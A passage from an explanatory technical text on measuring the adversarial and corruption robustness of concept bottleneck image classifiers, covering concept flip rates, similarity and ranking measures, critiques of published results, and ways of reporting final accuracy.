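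The flip rate can also be low when an attack erases every active concept. If the second model loses all 10 of its active concepts and gains none, the flip rate is still 10%, but $r$ and $J$ are zero. When most concepts are inactive, as in many vocabularies, the flip rate mostly reflects the stability of concepts that the user never sees listed.

The share of images with at least one flipped concept grows with the size of the vocabulary. If each concept flips independently on 1% of images, about 14% of images have a flip with 15 concepts and 68% with 112. This measure suits an application in which a single wrong concept is unacceptable, but it is of little use for comparing models with vocabularies of different sizes.

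If an image has no active concepts before the attack, $r$ and $i$ are undefined because they require division by zero. $J$ is also undefined if the attack adds no concepts to such an image. Evaluators can leave these images out or set $J$ to 1 when both lists are empty, but they should report which they did and how many images it affects.

### Unchanged concepts and correct concepts

All the measures so far compare the model with itself, so they show whether its concepts changed and not whether they are right. Concept accuracy under attack is the share of concept states that match the labels after the attack. The same two flips in the five-concept model can move it in either direction, depending on what the photograph shows:

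| Concepts truly present | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings, long tail | 100% | 60% |
| Black wings, long tail, white belly | 80% | 80% |
| Black wings, white belly | 60% | 100% |

Every flip of a yes-or-no concept either breaks a correct state or repairs a wrong one. The change in accuracy is therefore the number of repairs minus the number of breaks, divided by $K$, and accuracy can't fall by more than the flip rate. Stable accuracy may mean that nothing flipped or that breaks and repairs cancelled out, so it helps to report the two separately.

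Concept accuracy has the same weakness as the flip rate when few concepts are present. With 10 of 100 concepts present, a model that detects none of them still scores 90%. Concept accuracy can therefore look reassuring, as it does in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also scores how well the output obeys logical rules, such as two concepts excluding each other or a concept always accompanying a class. The paper tested a CBM trained on perturbed bird images with a kind of perturbation not used in its training. At the largest perturbation size, concept accuracy fell from 97.6% to 80.4%, while the rule score fell from 93.4 to 39.7.

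In a vocabulary of 112 concepts, an accuracy of 80.4% means about 22 wrong concepts per image, compared with fewer than 3 before the attack. An energy-based variant of the CBM had almost the same concept accuracy in that test, 80.7%, but a rule score of 66.7. The plain CBM's wrong concepts contradicted each other or the class far more often. A false concept that breaks no rule leaves the rule score unchanged, so this score can't replace concept accuracy. Such an error may also be harder for the user to notice, because there is no contradiction to raise suspicion.

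### Results for digits, birds and knee X-rays

Sinha and colleagues evaluated their three attacks with several of these measures. The figures are averages over three random seeds, again with 500 images per dataset. Besides joint and sequential training, they tried a hybrid that trains only the concept layer for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half. They also added their defence to the joint and hybrid versions. The "class only" figures below are for the baseline attack, which ignores the concepts, on the joint model.

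#### Erasure

| Dataset | Joint, class only | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Defended joint | Defended hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4% | 67 ± 5% | 44 ± 4% | 51 ± 4% | 22 ± 2% | 18 ± 2% |
| Birds | 1% | 66 ± 7% | 56 ± 4% | 59 ± 6% | 32 ± 2% | 23 ± 2% |
| Knee X-rays | 0% | 62 ± 3% | 54 ± 5% | 54 ± 4% | 5 ± 2% | 1 ± 0% |

The defence lowers the erasure rate on every dataset, by much more than the variation between seeds. The evidence that joint training makes concepts easier to erase is strong only for digits. On birds, the joint and sequential models differ by ten percentage points, with spreads of seven and four points. Three seeds are too few to tell whether a difference of that size is real.

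The attack makes a separate perturbed image for each active concept, so the 66% for birds counts concepts erased across different images. If a photograph has three active concepts and the attack can erase each of them, it scores 100%, even if each perturbed image still shows the other two concepts. A real attacker has to submit one image, and the 66% doesn't measure how many concepts would disappear from it.

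The confounding attack gives a better idea of what one image can lose, because it targets all the concepts with a single perturbation. For birds, Sinha and colleagues report the share of concepts retained, which gives the share lost:

| Budget | Joint: erased separately | Joint: lost together | Defended hybrid: erased separately | Defended hybrid: lost together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 69% | 23% | 39% |
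| 0.4 | 99% | 70% | 31% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 72% | 36% | 49% |

At a budget of 0.4, the attack can erase almost any individual concept of the joint model, but a single perturbed image still keeps 30% of the concepts. The confounding attack adds concepts as well as removing them, so an attack that only removed them might remove more.

The defended model's figures have a different problem. An image that loses several concepts at once also counts as a successful erasure of each one, so with the same budget and equally good optimisation, the rate for erasing concepts separately can't be lower than the share lost together. Yet it is 11 to 16 percentage points lower at all three budgets, probably because the confounding attack may take up to 5,000 steps and the erasure attack only 1,000. Unless the confounding figures include images whose class changed, at least 39% of the defended model's bird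 concepts can be erased at a budget of 0.2, and the published 23% is too low.

Counting only the targeted concept also misses damage to the others. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* reports that attacking any single attribute of a traffic sign, such as its colour, also sharply lowered accuracy on other attributes. In that dataset, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so the model may use the shape to recognise the colour. Training on attacks against randomly chosen attributes reduced the effect. An evaluator can detect such damage with a table that has a row for each attacked concept and a column for each concept that flips. Large numbers away from the diagonal mean an attack on one concept spreads to others.

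#### Introduction

| Model | Digits: introduced | Digits: retained | Birds: introduced | Birds: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, class only | 53% | 86% | 8% | 77% |
| Joint | 114% | 96% | 33% | 92% |
| Sequential | 71% | 93% | 30% | 97% |
| Hybrid | 102% | 94% | 31% | 95% |
| Defended joint | 18% | 96% | 13% | 93% |
| Defended hybrid | 13% | 96% | 23% | 97% |

A share of 114% is possible because $i$ divides the number of concepts the attack adds by the number that were active before it. The digit dataset, ConceptMNIST, has twelve concepts: one for each of the ten digits, one for curved lines and one for straight lines. A 7 activates "is a 7" and "straight line", while a 5 activates "is a 5" and both line concepts. Each image therefore starts with two or three active concepts, so $i$ could reach 500% or 300%, respectively, if the attack added all the others.

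An increase of 114% means 2.3 to 3.4 new concepts per image, which is only 23% to 38% of the nine or ten inactive concepts. At one point, Sinha and colleagues describe the figures as percentages of "non-relevant concepts successfully introduced", which suggests a share of the inactive concepts, but such a share could not exceed 100%. The bird and digit figures are also hard to compare. If a bird photograph has 30 active concepts, an increase of 33% means ten new ones, several times as many as in the digit image.

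The training methods hardly differ on birds, at 30% to 33% with spreads of three to five points. On digits, the class-only attack introduced 53%, far more than the concept attack did against either defended model. A large share of the joint model's 114% may therefore be damage that an attack would cause without targeting the concepts.

#### Confounding

For digits and birds, the table gives the Jaccard similarity, so lower values mean more damage. The knee concepts are continuous, so the last two rows give the average and smallest absolute change among an image's ten concepts. In those rows, higher values mean more damage.

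| Measure | Joint, class only | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Defended joint | Defended hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: $J$ | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Birds: $J$ | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Knee: average change | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |
| Knee: smallest change | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00031 | 0.000018 |

The defended bird models keep a similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the others. That is clearly better, but still low. If an attack only removed concepts, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that it had removed half of them.

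On knee X-rays, the ranking of the training methods depends on the attack. The joint model is the easiest to damage by erasure, but under the confounding attack its concepts move only about half as far as the sequential model's. The two tests measure different things. Sinha and colleagues count a knee concept as erased if its value moves by more than 2 in either direction, which is over three times the joint model's typical error on clean images (0.58). One attack can therefore succeed often by moving a single chosen concept a long way, while another moves all ten by a modest amount. It is unclear from the results why the joint model is more vulnerable to erasure and the sequential model to confounding, but they do show that joint training is not always less robust.

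The limit of 2 also means that the 62% for knees and the 66% for birds measure different things. A bird concept with a score of 0.51 counts as erased after a drop of 0.02, whereas every knee concept has to move by the same large amount to count.

#### Errors in the published formulas and tables

The formulas in the appendix of Sinha and colleagues' extended version interchange union and intersection, so anyone who reimplements these measures should use the definitions at the start of this section. In the five-concept example, the two lists share one concept and contain three in total. The printed formulas would give a retained share of 150% and a Jaccard similarity of 3, both impossible. Swapping the symbols back corrects these two but makes the introduced share $1 + i$ instead of $i$, or 150% instead of 50%. The reported results can't have come from the printed formulas, because the tables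 contain retained shares below 100% and similarities below 1.

The extended version also gives two conflicting results for the introduction attack on the defended hybrid bird model at a budget of 0.2. The main table reports 23% introduced and 97% retained, while an appendix table reports 7% and 61%. The appendix figures are identical to that model's result for the confounding attack, so they are probably a copying error. The conference version by Sinha and colleagues also reports 23% and 97% but doesn't include the appendix, so it can't confirm which pair is correct.

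The 23% at a budget of 0.2 is doubtful too. The same appendix table gives 12% at a budget of 0.4 and 14% at 0.5, and a smaller budget shouldn't let the attack introduce more concepts. If those two figures are right, the true value at 0.2 is at most about 12%. A reader can conclude that the defence reduced the number of introduced concepts, but not by how much.

### Observed and imposed flips

The term "concept flip rate" sometimes describes a model other than the classifier being tested. Zhang and colleagues use it for the average number of concepts that change inside their image generator. Small classifiers trained on the generator's own concept representation detect these changes. The rate is a count per image, not a proportion, so their value of 0.40 for birds means that an average of 0.4 out of 15 concepts change, or less than 3%.

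When the attack switches concepts in the generator, the number of flipped concepts is set to 1, 2, 5 or 10. When the attack adds noise to the latent code instead, the number is measured, but it still describes the generator. On birds it rises from 0.40 to 4.10 as the noise limit increases from 0.05 to 0.8. The CBM and the standard classifier receive the same pictures, so the number is the same for both and can't show which is more robust.

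This figure does not measure flips in the CBM's own concept layer, and it predicts class changes poorly. On the everyday objects of RIVAL-10, the strongest noise flipped an average of 8.36 of the generator's 18 concepts, yet the CBM changed its predicted class on only 0.02% of images. This result is not evidence that the CBM's concept layer collapsed while its head remained stable, because the 8.36 flips do not describe that layer. On birds, five imposed flips changed the CBM's class on 80.1% of images, while noise that flipped only 3.15 generator concepts changed it on 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that class changes follow the movement of the CBM's own concept scores more closely.

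*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) uses the same term for another quantity, the proportion of concepts that the experimenter flips, which ranges from 1% to 50%. The test compares concept representations that rely only on the annotations. One stayed fairly robust until the flip rate reached 25% or 50%, while another scored poorly at 10%. A higher flip rate here means a harsher test, whereas a higher rate of observed flips means a worse result.

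An experiment with a generator can also measure observed flips. The evaluator runs the original and altered pictures through the CBM, applies the threshold to both sets of scores and compares the lists. A flip is not necessarily a failure here, because the bird in the picture may have changed, and if it has, a CBM that still predicts the old concept is wrong. The useful figures are the share of imposed flips that the CBM detects and the number of other concepts that flip as well. Both depend on the generator drawing the requested change, so the evaluator should check a sample of the pictures.

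### Weighting the flips

A plain count treats all flips alike, although some matter much more to the predicted class. For a linear head, Sridhar works with the difference between two classes' weights, which determines how a concept affects the lead of one class over the other. Multiplying this difference by the change in the concept's score gives the concept's contribution. In the five-concept model, class A's lead falls from 1.4 to 0.7 over B and from 1.9 to 1.2 over C:

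| Concept | Flipped? | Effect on A's lead over B | Effect on A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | No | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Curved beak | No | −0.5 | 0 |
| Long tail | Yes | 0 | −0.3 |
| White belly | Yes | 0 | −0.2 |
| Red crown | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.7 | −0.7 |

B is the runner-up, and neither flip affects A's lead over it. The lead shrinks entirely because of two concepts that never crossed the threshold. If each flip were weighted by its effect on this lead, the total would be zero. That is correct for the flips, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't threaten the class either. The weights also depend on the rival class, so an evaluator has to specify which class that is. For a head that isn't linear, the gradient of the class scores can replace the weights, but it is only accurate for small changes.

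The distance between classes also helps show how serious a given number of flips is. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* counts the attributes in which the likely descriptions of two classes differ. If the closest classes differ in $d$ attributes, a description with up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ errors is still closer to the right class than to any other. In the paper's task of adding five handwritten digits, $d$ is 5, so up to two errors are tolerable. A model that uses this tolerance had up to 37% higher accuracy under attack than the best alternative when the attack targeted two digits, and its advantage tended to shrink when the attack targeted more. The researchers selected the attribute combinations to guarantee such distances. In an ordinary bird dataset, two similar species may differ in only one or two concepts, so a single flip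 could make one look like the other.

Flips that don't affect the class can still be costly to a user, as with the false bone spur on the knee X-ray. A missing spur could instead delay treatment that the patient needs. The two errors concern the same concept but need not be equally bad, so each concept $j$ should have one cost for being removed, $u_j$, and another for being added, $v_j$:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{j \in A \setminus B} u_j + \sum_{j \in B \setminus A} v_j.$$

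When every weight is 1, the weighted count is the ordinary number of flips. If a birdwatcher relies on the belly to tell two species apart and gives a false "white belly" a weight of 3, the weighted count for the five-concept attack is 4 instead of 2. Someone who knows the application should set the weights before the test, since an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can favour a particular model. The attack should try to increase the same weighted count, because one that only flips as many concepts as possible may use its budget on concepts with low weights and make the model look safer than it is.

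## Measuring changes in concept scores and rankings

Flip counts depend on a threshold, so they do not suit post-hoc CBMs or heads that take continuous scores as input. For these models, an evaluator can instead measure how much the scores or their order change.

### Distances between concept vectors

Let $s_k$ be the score of concept $k$ on the clean image and $s'_k$ its score after the attack. Two distances are in common use:

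$$D_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (s'_k - s_k)^2}, \qquad D_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s'_k - s_k|.$$

$D_1$ is the mean absolute change per concept, and $D_2$ is the L2 norm of the change in the concept vector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who flip concepts inside an image generator, average $D_2$ over images and call the result decision function sensitivity, although it measures changes in concept scores, not class scores.

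In the five-concept model, the attack changes the scores by −0.1, 0.25, −0.3, 0.2 and 0. The squares add up to 0.2025, so the L2 change is 0.45, and the mean absolute change is 0.17. Both measures include the rise in "curved beak", which the flip counts did not include.

An L2 change of 0.45 could also come from one concept moving by 0.45, or from all five moving by 0.2. The mean absolute change would be 0.09 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so reporting both distances helps distinguish a change concentrated in one concept from a change spread across several.

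Neither distance has a built-in scale. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues flipped ten generator concepts on birds, the CBM's concept vector moved by 4.46 on average, which they describe as limited. That description is hard to judge without a reference, such as the average distance between the concept vectors of two different clean photographs. Figures from different datasets are also not comparable. An average L2 change of 1.28 accompanied a changed class on 31.4% of bird images but on none of the RIVAL-10 images.

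The L2 change $D_2$ also grows with the number of concepts $K$. If every concept moves by the same amount, doubling $K$ multiplies $D_2$ by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With the strongest latent noise on RIVAL-10, $D_2$ rose from 1.95 with 18 concepts to 3.67 with 36, a factor of 1.88. After dividing by $\sqrt{K}$, it still rose from 0.46 to 0.61. Part of this remaining increase may only reflect a different score scale, because each vocabulary has its own CBM.

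### Changes in the ranking

A user often sees only the few highest-scoring concepts, in which case their order matters more than the exact scores. Three measures describe how the order changes:

- **Change of the top concept**: the share of images on which a different concept has the highest score after the attack.
- **Top-$k$ overlap**: the number of concepts that are among the $k$ highest both before and after, divided by $k$. Some papers report the Jaccard similarity of the two lists instead, which for an overlap of $o$ is $o/(2-o)$.
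- **Spearman rank correlation**: $\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum q_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$, where $q_k$ is the difference between concept $k$'s two ranks and no scores are tied. It is 1 for an identical order, −1 for a reversed one and close to 0, on average, for unrelated ones.

The clean order in the five-concept model is black wings, long tail, white belly, curved beak, red crown. After the attack, long tail drops to fourth place, and white belly and curved beak each move up one. The top concept is the same, the top-2 overlap is 50%, the top-3 overlap is 67%, and Spearman's $\rho$ is $1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. With so few concepts, a random shuffle would give 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so Spearman correlation is more informative for larger vocabularies.

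Ranking measures miss any change in scores that preserves the order, and they overstate swaps between concepts with nearly equal scores. If the top two concepts score 0.700 and 0.699, a negligible change can reverse them. Near-ties are common in a vocabulary of thousands of concepts, so an evaluator should also report how much the ranking changes after a harmless edit, such as saving the image again at high quality.

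Language models show why this baseline matters. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures the top-$k$ overlap between these features before and after an attack. The attacks reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%, but replacing one word with an ordinary synonym was alone enough to reduce it to 66–73%.

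### Standardising by the clean spread

Concepts often have different scales, which makes raw changes hard to compare. The usual remedy is to subtract each concept's mean over clean images, $\mu_k$, and divide by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$:

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_k$ expresses a change in the raw score in units of the concept's normal variation. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 0.3 for "long tail" and 0.05 for "white belly". The drop of 0.3 in "long tail" becomes −1, while the rise of 0.2 in "white belly" becomes +4. This is reasonable if "white belly" really varies so little in ordinary photographs. But a score may also vary little because the layer has never learned to detect the concept, or because almost no clean image contains it. Dividing by a tiny $\sigma_k$ then makes a trivial drift look like a large change.

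Standardising also changes the ranking, since it ranks first the concept that is the most standard deviations above its own average, rather than the one with the highest raw score. An evaluator should say which scores the ranking uses and report how many concepts have a very small spread, because dividing by a small spread can produce large values. When the classification head takes standardised scores as input, it receives these large values too, though their effect on the classification still depends on the weights.

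### Ten kinds of image corruption

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) applies these ranking measures to accidental damage. It tests three CBMs on CUB and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. All three use the same frozen CLIP network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. A concept layer computes the concept scores from the embedding, and a linear head takes the standardised scores as input.

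The three models are a label-free CBM, a post-hoc CBM and DCBM. DCBM uses image crops instead of words as concepts. It cuts training images into segments, groups similar ones and represents each group by one crop. The vocabularies range from 112 concepts for the post-hoc CBM on CUB to 4,589 for the label-free and post-hoc CBMs on ImageNet.

Four of the ten corruption types come from a standard benchmark: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate faulty sensors or obstructions, such as dead pixels, missing rows or a large patch over the picture. Each type has five severity levels. At the highest level, random dropout removes 22% of the pixels and patch masking covers 30% of the image. Some types are harder than others at the same level. No part of the models is trained on corrupted images, and each test image passes through the model twice, once clean and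 once corrupted.

The table gives averages over the ten types at severity 5.

| Model and dataset | Top concept changes | Top-5 Jaccard | Spearman | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 91% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 83% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 82% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM, CUB | 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
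| Label-free, CUB | 94% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 89% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.16 means that, on average, at most 1.4 of the top five concepts remain in the top five. Gaussian noise harms every model the most, reducing accuracy to 5–9% on ImageNet and 3–8% on CUB.

The share of images whose top concept changes is too sensitive to rank the harsher corruptions. With motion blur on CUB, DCBM's top concept changes on 83% of images at severity 1, 99% at severity 3 and 100% at severity 5. Spearman correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.31 to 0.11 over the same levels, so it still separates severities 3 and 5, where the first measure is at or near its maximum.

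A new top concept may also have no effect on the predicted class's score. Only about 1% of the weights in the label-free and post-hoc heads are non-zero, so a class's score depends on about 46 of the 4,589 concepts on average.

#### Where the damage occurs

At severity 5, the embeddings of clean and corrupted images have an average cosine similarity of 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB. Even under Gaussian noise, it is about 0.6. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the embedding's direction and that the damage shows mainly in the concept layer.

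The first half of that conclusion seems too generous. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.72 are 44 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 75% as long as either vector. In the label-free and post-hoc models, each concept score is a linear function of the embedding, so any change in the scores must come from a change in the embedding. Cosine similarity and rank statistics aren't on a common scale, so a low Spearman correlation after a cosine of 0.72 doesn't by itself show that the concept layer amplified the change.

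A better comparison is with a linear classifier that reads the same embeddings without any concepts, which the paper includes as a reference. These are the accuracies at severity 3:

| Model | ImageNet: clean, corrupted | Points lost | CUB: clean, corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 79.7%, 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4%, 59.1% | 22.3 |
| DCBM | 69.8%, 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8%, 35.1% | 40.7 |
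| Label-free | 75.5%, 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1%, 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0%, 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7%, 50.8% | 26.9 |

On ImageNet, the CBMs lose about as much accuracy as the classifier without concepts, so most of the loss probably happens before the concept layer. On CUB, they lose more than that classifier, and the concept layer or its head seems to add to the loss. The paper says that its statistics are correlational and don't divide the accuracy loss between the stages.

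#### A re-ranked layer with the same norm and entropy

DCBM passes its scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The 2,048 scores are nearly equal, so each $a_k$ is close to 1/2048, or about 0.0005. On clean images, a typical concept's score has a standard deviation on the order of 0.00001. Dividing by that standard deviation turns a shift of the same size into a change of about one standard deviation, which is enough to rearrange the ranking.

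Two common summaries of a vector are its norm, or overall size, and its entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread. Both can stay almost the same when the concepts' ranking changes, because neither depends on which concept holds which value. Suppose four concepts have softmax values of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and a corruption swaps the first and last. The L2 norm is still 0.5002 and the entropy is the same, but the highest concept is now the lowest. If each concept has a standard deviation of 0.01 on clean inputs, the standardised scores of the two swapped concepts have moved by two standard deviations in opposite directions. Real corruptions don't just swap values, but the norm and entropy still change very little when all the values are nearly equal.

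For DCBM at severity 5, the concept scores still sum to 1 by construction, the "relative L2 change" is under 0.1% and the entropy changes by less than 0.001. The L2 figure must refer to the vector's length rather than $D_2$, because a shift of 0.00001 in each of 2,048 concepts would make $D_2$ about 2% of that length. A monitor that tracks only the norm or entropy would therefore not detect the re-ranking. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues suggest monitoring ranks instead, but all their rank statistics compare a corrupted image with its clean version, which a deployed system doesn't have.

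They illustrate the effect with a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Moderate pixel dropout lowers the top concept's softmax value from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The clean spread is 0.00003, so the standardised score falls from 4.4 to 1.6. The model then predicts an American egret. Motion blur also reorders the concepts, but the model still recognises the cockatoo.

### The concepts that move most

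To find the fragile concepts, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues compute a shift score for each one, the mean absolute change over images $x$, the set of corruption types $F$ and the set of severities $S$:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{|F||S|}\sum_{f \in F}\sum_{v \in S} \mathbb{E}_x\left|s_k^{f,v}(x) - s_k(x)\right|.$$

DCBM's concept scores are taken before the softmax, because the softmax makes every value depend on all the others. Most concepts' scores change little, but a minority change a lot. On ImageNet, for example, DCBM's typical concept has a $d_k$ of about 0.05, and the most fragile reach about 0.12.

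Ranking concepts by $d_k$ is only fair if their scores share a scale. In the post-hoc CBM on CUB, each concept's scale depends on the arbitrary length of a fitted vector, so the ranking uses $d_k/\sigma_k$ instead. Even with a common scale, a low $d_k$ doesn't make a concept useful, because a concept score that is the same for every image has a $d_k$ of zero but carries no information.

To test whether the ranking is useful, they delete the concepts with the highest shift and retrain the head on clean images. They compare the result with the original model and with heads trained on random concept subsets of the same size. They choose how many concepts to delete by accuracy on corrupted training images, and report results on separate test images at severity 3.

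| Model and dataset | Concepts kept | Corrupted accuracy vs original | Corrupted accuracy vs random subset | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | +2.6 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | +1.5 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | +1.1 | 0.2–0.5 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | +11.2 | 0.5 |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | +4.4 | 0.4 |
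| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | +3.9 | 1.6 |

All changes are in percentage points. Random subsets of concepts never beat the original model, so the gain comes from which concepts remain, not from having fewer of them. The gain is small, recovering 3–5% of the accuracy lost to corruption on ImageNet and 7–23% on CUB.

The method used to retrain the head can distort such a comparison. One simpler method produced a head that was 4.4 to 10.6 points worse than the original on corrupted ImageNet images, even with all the concepts. Almost any pruned model would look good against that weaker head. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues therefore accept a retraining method only if it reproduces the original accuracy with all the concepts. This check is worth using in any test that removes concepts.

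In DCBM, the shift score partly measures crop quality. Stable concepts tend to be large, sharp crops of whole objects, while fragile ones are blurry slivers. Shrinking the crops of stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side raised their median $d_k$ from 0.044 to 0.106. With 200 concepts, the stable subset beat a random one by 4.7 points. Choosing large crops alone would have given 2.5 of those points.

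### Changes outside a concept's own region

A change in a concept score is not always an error. If a patch covers the bird's tail, the score for "long tail" arguably ought to change. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, had already built measures around this distinction. They call the part of an image needed to recognise a concept its local region, and they measure the absolute change in the concept's score in three situations:

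- **Locality leakage** is the largest change an attacker can cause by altering only pixels outside the region.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference in score between the image and any other image in the dataset with the same label for that concept.
- **Locality masking** is the change after blacking out either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region.

Each measure is an average over concepts. On synthetic pictures of squares and triangles, a seven-layer model recognised every concept correctly but had a leakage of 1.00, the maximum. Changes elsewhere in the picture could completely reverse its prediction for a shape. Leakage doesn't limit the size of those changes, so this result doesn't show that small ones would be enough.

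On CUB, blacking out the relevant body part changed the concept score by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model seems to infer the colour of the tail from the rest of the bird, which the species-wide CUB labels encourage. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider, at 0.144 for relevant regions and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

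A small change is therefore not always a good sign. A probabilistic CBM had values of only 0.008 and 0.007 on CUB, so it hardly reacted when the relevant part disappeared. The measures can also disagree. On the synthetic shapes, the same design lowered leakage from 1.00 to 0.64 but raised the effect of masking an unrelated shape from 0.05 to 0.33.

### From accidental damage to deliberate attack

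If a corrupted image changes the ranking of the concepts, anyone allowed to submit a similar image could exploit that. But the harshest corruptions are easy to see and change the image far more than most attacks are allowed to, so they are weak evidence of what an imperceptible change could do.

Stability under corruption is even weaker evidence of robustness to attack. Suppose a concept score is roughly linear in the pixel values near an image, with weights $w_i$. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each value by $\epsilon$ changes the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can shift the score by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$. If all the weights have the same size, the attacker's shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size CLIP uses,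 the factor is about 388.

The shift score has the same limitation. The concept ranking from a single corruption type correlates with the average ranking at only 0.65 to 0.71, so even accidental corruptions of different types disturb somewhat different concepts. An attacker can choose a direction that resembles none of the ten types. An evaluator would have to attack the pruned model itself before claiming that it resists attacks.

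Earlier evidence suggests that attacks aimed only at the class also rearrange concepts. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) attacked five standard image classifiers and automatically extracted recurring patterns from their internal layers. The representations of attacked and clean images differed more in deeper layers, and their cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of two networks. Some patterns changed rank, and strong attacks replaced some altogether. In one case, a weaker attack left every pattern with a recognisable counterpart, and the Spearman correlation between their importance before and after the attack was 0.6. These networks have no concept layer, and the patterns don't always have a clear meaning, so the numbers don't carry over to CBMs.

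To attack the scores of a CBM directly, an evaluator can use $D_2^2$, the squared L2 change, as the concept term in $J$. The attack has to start from a random point within the budget. The distance is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack starting there would never move, and the model would appear perfectly stable.

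## Reporting final accuracy together with concept changes

Two classifiers can lose the same number of concepts under attack while only one still classifies the bird correctly. An evaluation therefore needs to measure final accuracy as well as concept changes. It also needs to record both outcomes for each image, because separate averages don't show how often the class and the concepts fail on the same image.

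### Three measures of the final class

Let $t$ be the true class of an image, $\hat{y}$ the class the model predicts before the attack, and $\hat{y}'$ the class it predicts afterwards.

| Measure | Images counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | $\hat{y}' = t$ | All images |
| Prediction flip rate | $\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y}$ | All images |
| Attack success rate | $\hat{y} = t$ and $\hat{y}' \neq t$ | Images with $\hat{y} = t$ |

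If the model classifies every clean image correctly, the flip rate equals the success rate, and accuracy under attack is 100% minus either one. Once the model makes mistakes on clean images, the three measures separate. Here is an invented result for 1,000 images:

| Before the attack | After the attack | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
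| Wrong | Same wrong class | 120 |
| Wrong | Different wrong class | 60 |

Accuracy under attack is 62%, because the classifier labels 620 of the 1,000 images correctly. The flip rate is 28%, because the prediction changes on 280 images, including 60 that go from one wrong class to another. The attack success rate is 25%, or 200 out of 800.

Papers don't all define the success rate in the same way. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the correctly classified images, as the table above does. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images. In the example, dividing by all images gives 20% if only the images that the attack caused to be misclassified count as successes, and 38% if every image misclassified after the attack counts.

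The 20 images that the attack corrected also cause confusion. *RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Those perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the model misclassified before the attack counts as a failure even if the attack corrects it. By this definition, robust accuracy in the example is at most 60%, not 62%, and it could be lower because a better attack might cause more errors. An evaluator can get the 60% by attacking only the 800 correctly classified images and multiplying clean accuracy by the share that the model still classifies correctly: $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$.

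Corrected images also lead to underestimates of the success rate when it is calculated from the relative fall in accuracy, a common shortcut. Here the shortcut gives $(80 - 62)/80 = 22.5\%$, but the true rate is 25%. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut on 36 models and 19 attacks and found that its estimates were 3.09 percentage points too low on average.

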